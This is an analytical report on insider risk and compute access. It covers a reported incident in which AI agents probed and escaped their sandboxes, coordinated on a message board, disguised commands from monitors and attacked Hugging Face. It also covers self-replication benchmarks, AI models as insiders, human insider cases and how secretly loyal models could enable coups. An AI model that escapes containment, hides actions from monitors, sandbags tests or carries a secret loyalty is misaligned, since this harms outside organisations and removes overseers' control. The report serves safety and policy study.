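Time limits look more promising. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. Impossible tasks made this worse. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In a separate post about another long-running model, OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox's limits, while the new one often kept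 trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

The attack on Hugging Face also wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. But a time limit ends a run without erasing what the agents saved. The messages stayed in the library, where agents from later batches found them, and the agent that started the board passed its unfinished research to another agent with the same task. For a time limit to work, the company would also have to clear any storage the next run can read.

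Isolation was the limit that failed, because the agents needed something from outside the sandbox. OpenAI could have removed the library, but that would have made many ordinary tasks impossible, and evidence from ExploitGym suggests that agents start looking for a way out when a task is impossible. A company can reduce the problem by copying the required software into each sandbox beforehand and giving each agent its own login, though this is less convenient.

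### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI's first measures applied to one test and one family of models. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the connections between its research sandboxes and the internet. By 23 July it had reported shutting down every job involving the research model's family and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference with the model and others derived from it. The shutdown was still incomplete, because OpenAI then found another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

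The measures soon extended beyond that family. In an August post, OpenAI said it had paused inference with frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code, and acknowledged that the security work had brought great cost and delays to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold then, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

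The technical report also lists permanent changes. OpenAI now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet even indirectly, runs untrusted code in virtual machines and puts a second, independent set of network controls around the whole cluster. Jobs should not be able to alter their own network boundaries. The company is also extending software that monitors agents' actions and written reasoning. It expects staff paged about a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

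Even so, in September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and set teams of agents to break out of the research environment, which they did. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

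Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs are sufficient. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. An agent could have used one of them to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's unproven allegation that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

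### Whether a model can obtain compute for itself

A company's limits apply only to its own machines, so they would do little to stop an agent that could rent or steal computing elsewhere and move its weights there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a benchmark named RepliBench to measure the skills an agent would need to do this. UK AISI found that the five best models did consistently well at obtaining compute, for example at navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines they obtained.

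RepliBench tests the steps separately and often uses simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. UK AISI therefore concludes that a model that can't do all the steps probably can't replicate on its own, but that passing them all doesn't show it can, because it might still fail to put them together. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives results from the third quarter of 2025, finds that several of these abilities are improving, though only in controlled and simplified settings.

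Those results are over a year old, and the Hugging Face incident is now better evidence on the first step. In that incident, agents took over real computers belonging to several organisations, though nobody had told them to. Running a large model on such computers is much more demanding. An agent based on the model in the worked example would have to move 200 gigabytes of weights past whatever guards them and then find at least three data-centre chips to hold them, whereas a hijacked program can relay traffic without the weights or the chips.

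In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models did. The institute has since changed the security of its own test environment and says work remains.

People can also direct agents to steal access to AI models. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an operator who had an agent look for credentials to Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers run models from several developers. The agent spent two weeks attacking Perplexity, an AI search company, and at its peak made more than 200 requests a second, but got nothing. At a second company it took over a customer's workspace and obtained working Amazon credentials, but these did not include permission to use Bedrock. That account had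 only the access it needed, which kept the agent from the models after the other defences had failed.

### AI models as insiders

ROME's developers had assigned it the chips that it diverted, and OpenAI had issued the login that its agents first used to leave messages. Security specialists call a person whose legitimate access enables them to do harm an insider. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should treat AI models as insiders too. Their memorandum, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, came out in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

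The argument starts from the official definition of insider risk, in which an insider has authorised access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that harms national security. AI models now have such access, since the US military runs them on classified networks and more than 1.3 million people have used its GenAI.mil platform. In tests, models have leaked information, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights and lied about what they had done. Yet most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that look for insiders may not cover models.

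Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model under attack in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and monitoring. Agencies should also define in advance which behaviour should lead to a model losing access. They concede that misbehaviour in an artificial test does not show that a model will misbehave in use. The Hugging Face attack weakens that reservation, though the agents there were also running without their usual safeguards.

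The definition includes unwitting harm, so people can apply it without first settling whether a model has intentions, which is a strength of the proposal. But the memorandum also calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, which is too strong.

Trusting a model means trusting every copy of it, 10,000 in the worked example, whereas trusting an employee affects only one account. If one copy tends to break rules when a task is impossible, the others probably do too. A human conspiracy of 700 would have to recruit each member, any of whom might report it, but many of OpenAI's agents had the same weights and met the same obstacle. METR's investigators found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

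Much of what restrains employees has no clear counterpart for AI agents. An employee who steals data risks losing her job and going to prison, but an agent's run ends within hours or days whatever it does. Some of the agents at OpenAI also accepted failing a task to help the group.

Vetting a model also differs from vetting an applicant, because an agency can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times. But the results may not hold under other conditions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold, with the same weights, when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. An agency that cleared a model in that setup would know little about how it behaves without those instructions and software.

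An employer's largest advantage over a model is in monitoring. The employer can record every command and read the reasoning that the model writes before acting, which no employer can do with a person. Agents try to tamper with those records, as the disguised commands at OpenAI show, so the monitor has to keep its own copy where the agents can't reach it.

Removing a model is also more thorough than dismissing an employee, who leaves with everything she knows. A model can't act once the company has locked away all copies of its weights, but others can still use what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model came across signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the library's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. They then took control of a cloud cluster in the research environment, which gave them the kind of access needed to set other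 users' limits.

An insider programme for AI would therefore have to approve a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and repeat the tests whenever any of these changed. The rules for human insiders that transfer most easily are those that don't depend on judging someone's character. A company can give each agent its own login, grant only the access its current task requires, and withdraw that access when the task ends. It can make these changes far more often than any employee would tolerate.

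## Recorded misuse of computing access by researchers and developers

Insider misuse means using legitimate access for a purpose the owner did not allow. In an early and mild example, Allan Scherr tampered with his usage record at MIT to get more hours for his own research. More recent cases fall into four kinds, according to motive: private gain, such as making money from the machine's time; sabotage of a colleague's work; espionage, which passes secrets to a government or rival; and carelessness, in which the insider intends no harm but takes a shortcut that lets someone else do harm.

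The motive affects how easily the owner will notice misuse. Stolen computing time shows up in usage records if anyone compares them with the approved projects. Sabotage looks like an ordinary fault. A spy can leave every machine working normally, and a careless mistake may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

### Private gain

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university supercomputers that researchers use remotely through accounts. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to March 2014 describes an unnamed researcher who misused more than $150,000 of computer time at two universities to mine bitcoin. Mining earns new units of the currency through deliberately laborious calculations. The bitcoin he mined was worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

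The researcher claimed to be testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both universities thought he might have tried to hide his activity, for instance by reaching one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe. The inspector general's office learned of the mining from reports it received and does not explain how he was first detected. He lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended him from receiving funding from any federal agency. The office lists the case as an administrative investigation rather than a criminal one.

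At the prices of the time, the researcher made at most seven cents from mining cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing he used. He profited only because he wasn't paying for the machines. An owner therefore can't assume that people won't misuse a machine just because it is badly suited to making money.

According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018), an auction of the bitcoin returned almost $820,000 to NSF, more than five times the cost of the computer time. The gain was luck, because the price of bitcoin had risen steeply, and the researcher could have kept the profit if nobody had caught him. The auction also couldn't give other scientists back the hours they might have used.

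### Sabotage

Tian Keyu was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, from 2021 until August 2024, while he was a student at Peking University. He admits that he interfered with another intern's computing jobs. He and his former colleagues disagree about how often and why he did it, and how much damage he caused.

ByteDance said in an internal notice in November 2024 that an intern, unhappy with how his team shared out resources, had written and altered code to attack the training of a research project (凤凰网 [Phoenix], *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026). Online rumours put the damage much higher, but ByteDance called claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars gross exaggerations, according to Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The company also denied that the attack affected 8,000 chips or its main large models,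 according to 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026).

Tian gave his account at length on a podcast in October 2026. Several people involved then circulated a rebuttal, which three members of the affected project endorsed by name. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares the two accounts. The site checked the witnesses' public profiles, which supports their identities but doesn't confirm every detail of their story.

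| | Tian | Former colleagues | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five times in ten days | Four months | June and July 2024 |
| Target | One intern's programs | A research project on about 100 chips, then Goku, a larger video-generation project | One research project |
| Method | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze jobs | Altered code in several parts of the training process | Written and altered code |
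| Damage | Disruption to that intern's experiments only | Months of debugging by researchers and infrastructure staff | Wasted computing resources |

According to the colleagues, Goku's training failed repeatedly from May to July. When a few machines in a large job go wrong, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. The faults were also intermittent, so a repair could seem to work when it hadn't. The colleagues say Tian attended the meetings where the team tried to find the cause, which would mean the investigators were discussing their theories with the person responsible.

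The team found the tampering by chance on 30 July, when someone examining a faulty job noticed strange changes to the code that feeds training data to the chips. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day the team found what looked like sabotage code in Tian's personal directory. Tian says the company then withdrew his access so quickly that he couldn't open its messaging app.

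According to the colleagues, an intern could log in to a machine assigned to someone else and change the code it ran. Neither side describes a stolen password. Research teams often allow such access so that people can help each other, and here it apparently made both the sabotage and the search for it possible.

The colleagues also accuse Tian of deceiving the team on VAR, an image-generation project he led that involved more than 1,000 chips. They say the model he gave the team to test was really PixArt, which anyone could download, and that he had the software add the word "City" to every request so that nobody would notice the results matched PixArt's. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to this allegation when 凤凰网 published its article. If the allegation is true, access to the chips also let Tian mislead the team about what it was getting in return for them.

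Tian has given two different accounts of his motive. On the podcast he said he had never been short of chips and had acted because the other intern was stopping people's programs. In an interview with Bloomberg, which IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* summarises, he said he had shut down the intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. In both accounts, the quarrel was about who could use the machines.

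ByteDance at first left the matter to Tian's university. According to someone inside the company, it decided to sue because he kept denying responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. It asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The court found that Tian had broken his contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, but rejected the demand for an apology. Reports differ on whether that sum includes the wages he lost. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still undecided in October 2026.

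Tian's career has continued since the dispute. In December 2024 a paper on which he was first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company, valuing it at $200 million. He said the attention had certainly helped the business.

### Espionage

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with intercepting private conversations. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises the complaint. On 30 September staff found an encrypted audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan had no permission to enter the room. Cameras allegedly recorded him near it several times and, on 5 October, checking behind the television. Later that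 day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

His legitimate access mattered mainly for the alleged preparation, because it got him into the building and let him search company information. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, a court filing alleges that he used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegations concern recordings and internal documents, not chips. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, the company has seen no sign that he accessed its source code, customer data or model weights without permission.

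It isn't clear that this was espionage. Senior officials initially presented it as a matter of national security. In The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*, the FBI's director calls protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Prosecutors were more cautious about the motive. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* describes a filing in which they cited the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. They argued that recording the meetings was criminal whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both.

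By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. The judge, who had earlier refused bail, granted it and said there was "no spy story" at present. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* also reports that a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have such material for his work, so its presence doesn't prove theft. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

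In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics.

The Twitter case shows most clearly how employees' ordinary access can be used for spying, although it involved users' personal data rather than computing power. The San Francisco Examiner's *Two former Twitter employees, Saudi businessman accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* describes the original 2019 charges. Abouammo managed media partnerships and allegedly received more than $300,000. An engineer, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly gained unauthorised access to more than 6,000 accounts in about six months of 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia the day after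 Twitter confronted him, before prosecutors could charge him. Starting the month he left, Twitter restricted user information to employees whose duties required it.

### Carelessness

In the best-documented case of carelessness, a login was shared and an alert was dismissed before the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI intended harm.

Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that its staff often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes used for testing models, without always checking the changes for security flaws. They did not link any particular change to the agents' escape, and OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. An engineer who loosens a sandbox's restrictions to get a test working has permission to do so and may save her team a day, but she may also leave a gap that others could find, possibly including the agents being tested.

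Access can also be broader than anyone's work requires. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anybody with access could read technical details of many unrelated projects. Its size may once have discouraged intruders, but they can now use AI agents to search it. OpenAI responds that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

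Broad access becomes dangerous when an outsider takes over an honest employee's account. In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security company, used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and tightened its defences. In an earlier break-in, a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, so those channels evidently contained some information about the model.

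Old accounts create a similar opening for misuse. In its report for the period ending March 2014, the NSF inspector general repeated a finding from fiscal year 2010 that the foundation needed to remove the accounts of departed employees and contractors more promptly. The finding concerned NSF's internal systems rather than the university supercomputers, and the report does not link it to any misuse. But it shows that a simple administrative problem can last for years when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

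### How common misuse is

These cases are too few and too unevenly reported to give a rate. ByteDance publishes one of the few company-wide counts. According to IT之家's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026), the company dismissed 114 employees in mainland China for serious breaches in the second quarter of 2026, referred eight of them to the judicial authorities and sued six. Some had used their system permissions to look up confidential information and pass it to other companies. Others had helped outsiders find such information to show off. One employee who was about to leave had copied an internal code repository.

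The 114 dismissals cover more than computing access, and the notice does not say how many people could have committed the same offences. The figure also includes only people ByteDance caught. If the company catches half of all offenders, it missed another 114 that quarter, and if it catches a tenth, it missed about 1,000. Nobody outside the company can tell what share it catches, and the company may not know either.

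The known cases probably also overrepresent clumsy insiders. A colleague may notice altered code, and a cleaner can find a recorder behind a television, but someone who reads a file she is allowed to open leaves little to notice. Tian's colleagues took months to recognise sabotage that, by their account, was disrupting their work the whole time.

Where the facts are reasonably clear, the insiders needed little special access and had ordinary motives. The NSF researcher wanted money and used the supercomputers remotely. Tian was an intern with a grievance about how his team shared its machines. Published accounts do not show that Tian, the NSF researcher or Alfozan could administer a whole cluster or change the weights of a leading model, so these cases provide little evidence about how people with the most privileged access behave.

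No one in these cases tried to take control of a powerful AI system, but that is weak evidence that nobody will. When an event has not happened in $n$ opportunities, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability, with 95% confidence, at

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if 1,000 developers had held highly privileged access for three years without a single attempt to misuse it, the true rate could still be as high as one attempt per 1,000 developers per year. This estimate assumes that any earlier attempt would have been discovered.

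## Whether a developer with exclusive access could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the AI strategy institute Forethought, considers a time when AI outperforms the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. It argues that one person or a small group could then use the AI to take over a country, even an established democracy, if they had far more access to it than the recorded insiders are known to have had. The report is mostly about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A developer matters to its argument either as a founder who still directs the technical work or as an engineer whose help a leader needs.

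A coup is an illegal takeover of a state by a small group. Military officers usually seize power abruptly, while a head of state may take it over years by weakening the courts and legislature. In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson used an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Officers want to be on the winning side and don't want to fight each other, so the plotters try to convince every unit that the others have already joined. A tenth of the army can be enough if the plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have won, and nobody objects.

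But the plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need officials and workers to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. He argues that AI could free a ruler from depending on other people.

### Three routes and their use of compute

In the most overt route, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty, a leader replaces soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey one person. In one of their examples, a head of state wants robot soldiers quickly during a crisis with a rival power, and insists that they follow his orders as commander-in-chief. The robots are trained to obey both him and the law, but their training does not settle which comes first. Compute matters here because more chips can run more replacements. The leader's power comes mainly from his office, though, so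 someone who controlled only a computing cluster would have no army to automate.

Another route is a secret loyalty, where someone trains a model to appear to serve its users while advancing another person's interests. This is harder than planting a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs, because the model has to pursue its hidden aim in situations nobody planned for. The person training it needs permission to change the weights, enough compute to retrain the model, and probably more compute to work out how it can pass other people's tests. The first such model is the hardest to make. If the company then uses that model to build the next one, it can pass the loyalty on, and an army might buy a model with the same loyalty several generations later.

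With exclusive access, a few people have far better AI than anyone else and use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons. Compute is part of the advantage, because two people with the same model weights can get very different results if one can run more inference. OpenAI's o1 model improved from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it could use more compute.

A plotter could combine these routes. A chief executive whose engineers are AI systems loyal to her could have them make the next model loyal to her too, without any other human knowing. That model could then do its best work for her and give her opponents bad advice.

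### Access inside a company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Customers use a model that the company has tested and trained to refuse dangerous requests, but employees may be able to use a "helpful-only" version, kept for research, that complies with every request. They may also be able to retrain the model or rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each request.

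The model may also have more freedom inside the company, where it might start large jobs on the cluster, edit the company's code, or change how its successors are trained and monitored. Stix and colleagues were mostly reasoning about what was possible, because companies had published little about their internal practices.

A request for unrestricted internal access can sound alarming even when it is proper. The Hugging Face incident has since provided a public example, in which OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on an unreleased model for a legitimate test.

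Internal models can also be well ahead of public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. During such a period, a company might give access to all its staff, to chosen teams, to a few leaders, or only to the chief executive. With narrower access, fewer people can misuse the model, but fewer also know what it can do or would notice misuse.

### The premises

The argument that someone could use such access to seize power depends on four premises:

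1. AI can replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power now requires.
2. One person or a small group can direct most of the compute.
3. Other people cannot see what is happening and stop it in time.
4. Someone with that access would try.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and established democracies have had few military coups because their troops stay loyal. The evidence that AI could take the soldiers' place, and everyone else's, is a projection. Davidson and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the largest AI company will have about $10^{23}$ usable operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI got as much out of each operation as a brain does, the number of copies the company could run at once would be between

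$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 1 \text{ million} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10 \text{ billion}$$

Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American worker works about 1,800. The range is enormous because so little is known about the brain's computing power, and equal efficiency is an assumption. Physical work is also uncertain. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 with mass production, but building robots that match people at every task will still take large technical advances.

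Davidson raised a serious objection himself in the interview. A real army would use hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and a company would have to make all of them secretly obey one person. Contractors would be reviewing the designs, and an army already worried about Chinese spies would be looking for tampering. He thinks this may prove impossible. But he suggests that plotters could succeed if 10% of the systems obeyed them and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

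This objection weakens the case that a developer could seize power much more than the case that a president could. Davidson told AXRP that it was unclear whether exclusive access alone would be enough. The most obvious way to use that access would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the government and army. The alternative is to build new weapons in automated factories, which depends on what he called "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI.

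He was also unsure in 2025 how soon AI would be good at political strategy. He expected AI to become good at persuasion sooner, because models train on many conversations that show what persuades people. Political plans play out over a long time in a complicated society, so there are few results to score in training.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about hacking. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that AI can already replace some of the skilled people a plotter might need, but breaking into servers is very different from governing a country or holding its capital city.

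### Directing most of the compute

Company leaders already have great influence over who gets compute. Davidson and colleagues expect that influence to grow, because a company will let fewer employees use its models freely as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand an exemption from these limits, saying she needs it to be productive. A head of state could demand the same access for national security, and employees would find it hard to refuse either of them.

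However, a company depends on its employees, who use the cluster for their research. If a chief executive took over the cluster, that research would stop and hundreds of people would want to know why. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, added that staff move between companies and take information with them. Davidson agreed that a company couldn't simply tell its employees to keep quiet about a coup.

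According to the report, those employees may no longer be there. Researchers have access to the best models today because they do the research, and once AI can do it, a few leaders could run the whole process. This argument holds only if the automation is nearly complete, because even a few people who can still read the list of running jobs might notice something wrong and tell others.

Inserting a secret loyalty would not take most of the compute. Davidson thinks the people best placed to do it are those who carry out the final stages of training, which give a model its personality and goals. They could add a stage and leave it out of their records. They would do best with help from the team that tests for misalignment, but access to that team's code might be enough, because they could then train the model to pass its tests. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that a handful of engineers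 with ordinary compute quotas could do this.

Rival companies are another obstacle, because they could still respond if someone controlled one company's compute. Davidson thinks that even two separate companies would provide much of the protection. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI operate a robot while the other company's AI could shut it down.

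He and his co-authors reply that the number of leading projects may shrink, because training costs are rising and a government might merge the projects into one. A lead could also widen quickly once AI does AI research. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after that research is fully automated, better software alone would produce as much progress as the previous three years. But they also list evidence against further concentration. From 2000 to 2020, four organisations made the models that cost the most to train, and more than twenty have made such models since. They consider the reasons to expect concentration stronger, but their case rests mainly on forecasts, while the count of organisations is historical evidence.

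### Acting unseen

When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, no rule required companies to publish what their internal models could do, though several had promised to share some of this information. An outside auditor might have weaker AI than the company, or no access to its training data. A secretly loyal model could also underperform on purpose when outsiders tested it.

Regulators may have more power over a developer's internal use of AI than it appears. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. A regulator would still have to adopt that reading and know where to look for internal use.

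Davidson's strongest doubt about a company coup is that nobody can predict how good future tests for secret loyalties will be. If someone has kept a model's weights, a new method might expose a secret loyalty five years later. Training data leaves records, and some employees have tools for analysing a model closely. He suspects that until quite late in AI's development, anyone considering the plan would conclude that they might get caught. But a test developed after a coup would come too late to prevent it, and a president wouldn't have to hide the loyalty, because he could openly demand loyal systems and claim a legal right to them.

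The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. If OpenAI could overlook for weeks what its own agents were doing, outsiders are unlikely to spot a careful plan inside a company. But the agents set off alarms and left a long trail of messages for investigators to read, and a plotter would have to leave far less evidence to go unnoticed.

In 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, was too dangerous for public release. It limited access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which received the model for defensive work. This fits the prediction that companies will keep the most powerful hacking tools from the public and decide for themselves who gets them. The case doesn't show that a company can keep such a tool to itself unnoticed, because Anthropic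 announced the model and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it.

### Wanting to try

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotter starts by wanting something more modest than a coup and considers one only when a clear opportunity appears. They make no claim about how many people would seize power if they could. In the interview, Davidson said that many people want power and that company leaders would probably use AI to increase their own influence somewhat.

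He cited Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and said that Musk was changing its instructions to promote political views he liked. Stix and colleagues cite a report, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, that Grok 3 was at one point instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This is weak evidence that anyone would attempt a coup, which requires far more nerve than changing a chatbot's instructions. It better supports the claim that people inside a company can steer a widely used model towards particular interests.

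Filan argued that a sensible executive would be afraid of her own AI, because a model that can hide its loyalty to her can also hide a loyalty to itself. She already has a comfortable life, and even if she were 95% sure that the model was on her side, using it to seize power would mean taking a one in 20 chance of handing the world to it.

Davidson was not convinced. He argued that the company could check for hidden goals with tests it had never trained the model to pass. If it had already decided that the model was safe enough to sell widely, adding a loyalty to the chief executive wouldn't obviously make it less safe. But he conceded that a plotter would want to get her AI into the army before a rival's, and that anyone seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to rush it.

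Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought some of the steps fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing the most powerful AI. He was more doubtful that a leader would do something egregious and that the plan would work technically. Giving each of these doubtful steps about 40%, as he did, produces

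$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

and the other steps bring the total closer to 10%. If the doubtful steps were 20% each, their product would be only 4%. He also wondered whether his figure should be higher, because a company and a head of state could each attempt a coup separately.

Past cases cannot settle these numbers. The premise about replacing people is probably the weakest for a developer who controls only a cluster, since she would still have to turn a great deal of AI labour into control over an army and a government. The argument is more convincing for a president who gains control of a cluster, or for a developer who works with a president.

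### A month alone with the cluster

Suppose the creator of a company's best model asks the board for sole use of the whole cluster for one month. She says that the model has a dangerous fault that appears only at full scale, that other users' jobs interfere with her tests, and that she can't share the details widely because attackers could exploit them.

The cluster has 100,000 H100-class chips. In a month she could complete a training run of about $10^{26}$ operations, or run about a million copies of a model with 100 billion weights. If AI could already do all of its own research, she might gain even more from the month. Davidson gives a 40% chance to three years of progress in four months, which averages nine months of progress each month. Her colleagues would lose their access that month and couldn't run any tests they had planned for her model.

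An honest developer spends the month fixing the fault, then gives her colleagues the repaired model and a full record of what she ran.

A creator who is honest but mistaken makes the same request, keeps the same records, and believes what she reports to the board. She might have misdiagnosed the problem, so that her repair makes it worse. Or she might have relied on AI assistants that passed their own goals on to the new model.

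The ambitious creator also repairs the fault, because she needs a result to show. She then retrains the model to be secretly loyal to her, which takes about seven hours if it needs 1% of the compute of a $10^{26}$ run. She may think she is doing the right thing, in which case she could truthfully tell the board that she meant well. Davidson and colleagues include among possible plotters people who believe that the alternative to seizing power is a catastrophe.

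What an observer can learn depends on their own access.

| Observer | Can they tell honest from ambitious? | Can they tell honest from mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre operator, who sees chips in use, power and network traffic | No | No |
| Cluster administrator, who sees job names, running times and files | Sometimes, if the creator can't edit the records | No |
| Colleague who reads the training code and data | Often, if the extra training stage is there to read | Sometimes, if the mistake is in the code or data |
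| Auditor who tests the finished weights | Only if the tests catch a loyalty that she trained the model to hide | Only if the tests reveal the fault |

The first row covers almost everyone outside the company. The creator can also influence some of the others. If having sole use makes her the administrator for the month, she can edit the records. If AI wrote most of the code, a colleague may not be able to read it all.

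The request itself tells the board very little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance that an ambitious creator does this}}{\text{chance that any other creator does this}}$$

If one creator in 100 is ambitious, and ambitious creators are twice as likely as the others to make such a request, then a request raises the odds that its creator is ambitious from 1:99 to 2:99. The chance is still only about 2%.

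The board could learn more by offering her the month on condition that someone else keeps the records. Suppose 60% of ambitious creators would refuse, as would 20% of the others, who might reasonably worry about leaks or delay. A refusal would then triple the odds that she is ambitious, raising the chance to about 6%, so most people who refused would still be innocent. An acceptance would halve the odds, but it wouldn't help the board tell whether she was mistaken, because a mistaken creator doesn't think she has anything to hide.

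These percentages are invented, but other plausible values would also leave the board unsure. It would have to choose mostly by comparing what each kind of creator could do with the month. Refusing is also risky, because if the creator is right, a dangerous fault stays in the model. Her colleagues are best able to check whether the fault is real, and they would need part of the cluster to do it.

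## Giving developers limited access, and what the limits cost

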